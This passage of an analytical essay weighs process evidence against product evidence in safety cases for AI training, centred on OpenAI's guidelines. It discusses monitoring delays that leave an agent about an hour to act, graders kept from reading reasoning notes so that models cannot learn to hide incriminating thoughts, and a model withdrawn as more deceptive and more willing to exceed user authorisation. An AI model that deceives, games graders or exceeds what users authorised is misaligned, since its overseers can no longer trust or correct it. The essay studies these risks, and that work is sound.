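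Under the guidelines, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. For the training itself, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, records that nobody can alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested.

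Much of this evidence supports the claim that the training run will do no harm while it is under way. Evidence about the process bears directly on that claim, just as a laboratory's seals and air filters are evidence that it can safely handle a dangerous microbe. But the claim can be true even if training produces a bad model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes this distinction explicit. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach.

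Even this narrower claim is hard to establish, because the sandbox has to contain a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandbox, including copies saved during the run. That is a good test against those models, but it does not show what a later copy could do if an ability appears abruptly. Monitoring also takes time. Help Net Security reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For a likely serious violation, its teams then had up to 30 minutes to dismiss the alert as a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore act for about an hour even if everyone met their targets.

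One of the guidelines shows why facts about training matter for judging a finished model. Monitors read the intermediate notes of reasoning models for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI wants to keep these notes hidden from the automated graders that assign rewards, because a model could otherwise earn more reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts, and clean notes would stop being evidence of good behaviour. Someone who examines only the finished model may be unable to tell whether its notes are clean because it behaves well or because training taught it to write clean notes, so they also need to know how the company trained it.

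OpenAI also measures the model. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned actions, and it runs fixed sets of tests on each generation of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so these results are proxies. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests could be used to rank models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

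OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently because of tests of the model more than records of its training. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The two models came from the same company within weeks of each other, so a regulator who approved the newer one based on the company's record with the older one would have made a mistake.

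Outside assessors will look at both kinds of evidence. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
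- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while employees used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the first is about the process, and it does not imply any of the others. The insecure code examples gave GPT-4o no incentive to recommend enslaving humans, but it did so after training on them. But finding that training rewarded subversion would be a serious warning, whatever the tests showed.

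thezvi thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but that following all of them would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on lists of known risks, which is reasonable when nobody has thought of the properties in question. He would also count a prevented attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, which would give developers more data from the same training run.

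Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making model releases depend on safety cases. He says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also thinks that checks at deployment come too late, but this is less of a problem for OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training. His main objection is persuasive for claims about how a capable model will behave. It is weaker against claims that a model is unable to do something, or that a sandbox contains it, because testers can at least try to disprove those.

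The frameworks differ in what they accept as evidence.

| Framework | Evidence about the process | Evidence about the product |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Plans, reviews, and links between requirements, code and tests | Test results and structural coverage |
| Learning assurance | Data requirements, training records and independent checks of both | Performance on new data and on the aircraft's computer |
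| AMLAS | Reviewed requirements, data specifications and a development log | Results from independent testers and from tests of the whole system |
| Lee and colleagues | Links from risks to safety measures and test results | Experiments, study of internal mechanisms, comparisons, proofs and data from use |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Reviews of data and graders, dissenting reports, approvals and attacks on the sandbox | Alignment tests and alerts during training |

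### Do controlled processes lead to fewer defects?

If good processes reliably led to good models, regulators could give more weight to the middle column of that table. There is some evidence that better processes lead to better products in conventional software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from one large company. They rated how disciplined each project's process was on a standard scale and found that a 1% higher rating was associated with about 1.6% higher quality, measured by defect counts.

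In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) found that the tests they added to reach the structural coverage required for level A revealed important errors that tests written from the requirements had missed. The added tests took about 40% of the total testing time. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, however, German (2003) reported that a later inspection of software for military aircraft found no discernible advantage in code developed to level A over code developed to level B, which has slightly less strict rules.

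*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) is the study most relevant to learned systems, and covers 7,545 defects from projects at one company. Defects from projects with better processes were less likely to be severe, especially in large or complex systems. The benefit was smaller where requirements were ambiguous, unclear or incomplete. Requirements for a pedestrian detector have all three problems, so the finding gives some reason to expect process control to help less in machine learning, though the study contained no learned systems.

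These studies are weak evidence about cause and effect. None of the researchers assigned processes to teams at random, and companies with disciplined processes may also have better engineers or easier customers. The satellite study covers only one program.

There seems to be no study comparing the defects of learned models from teams that followed a defined process with those from teams that didn't. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that held the process constant, such as D'Amour and colleagues' work with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. A record of the process would have been the same for all 50 unless it included the seed, yet some performed much better than others on pixelated photographs.

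A proper trial would be large. Suppose that 40% of teams normally produce a detector with a serious hidden fault, and that following AMLAS would halve this share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. That may be feasible with students and small models, but not with frontier models, which only a few companies can train.

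In the meantime, only a company's track record could give its process a numerical value. Suppose a regulator thinks a detector is equally likely to be sound or to fail on one image in 10,000. If the detector passes 3,000 test images without an error, the probability that it is sound rises only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that nine in ten earlier detectors from the same process turned out to be sound. This record would justify a probability of 90% before any testing. Without it, the regulator would need about 22,000 test images without an error to reach the same probability.

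Aircraft makers can point to decades of flights with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors. Developers of language models have no such record, and they change both the process and the model it starts from with nearly every generation. OpenAI's guidelines include a way to begin collecting one. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers would rerun parts of the training with something removed or changed to find out which part of the process caused the behaviour, and the company would publish the findings.
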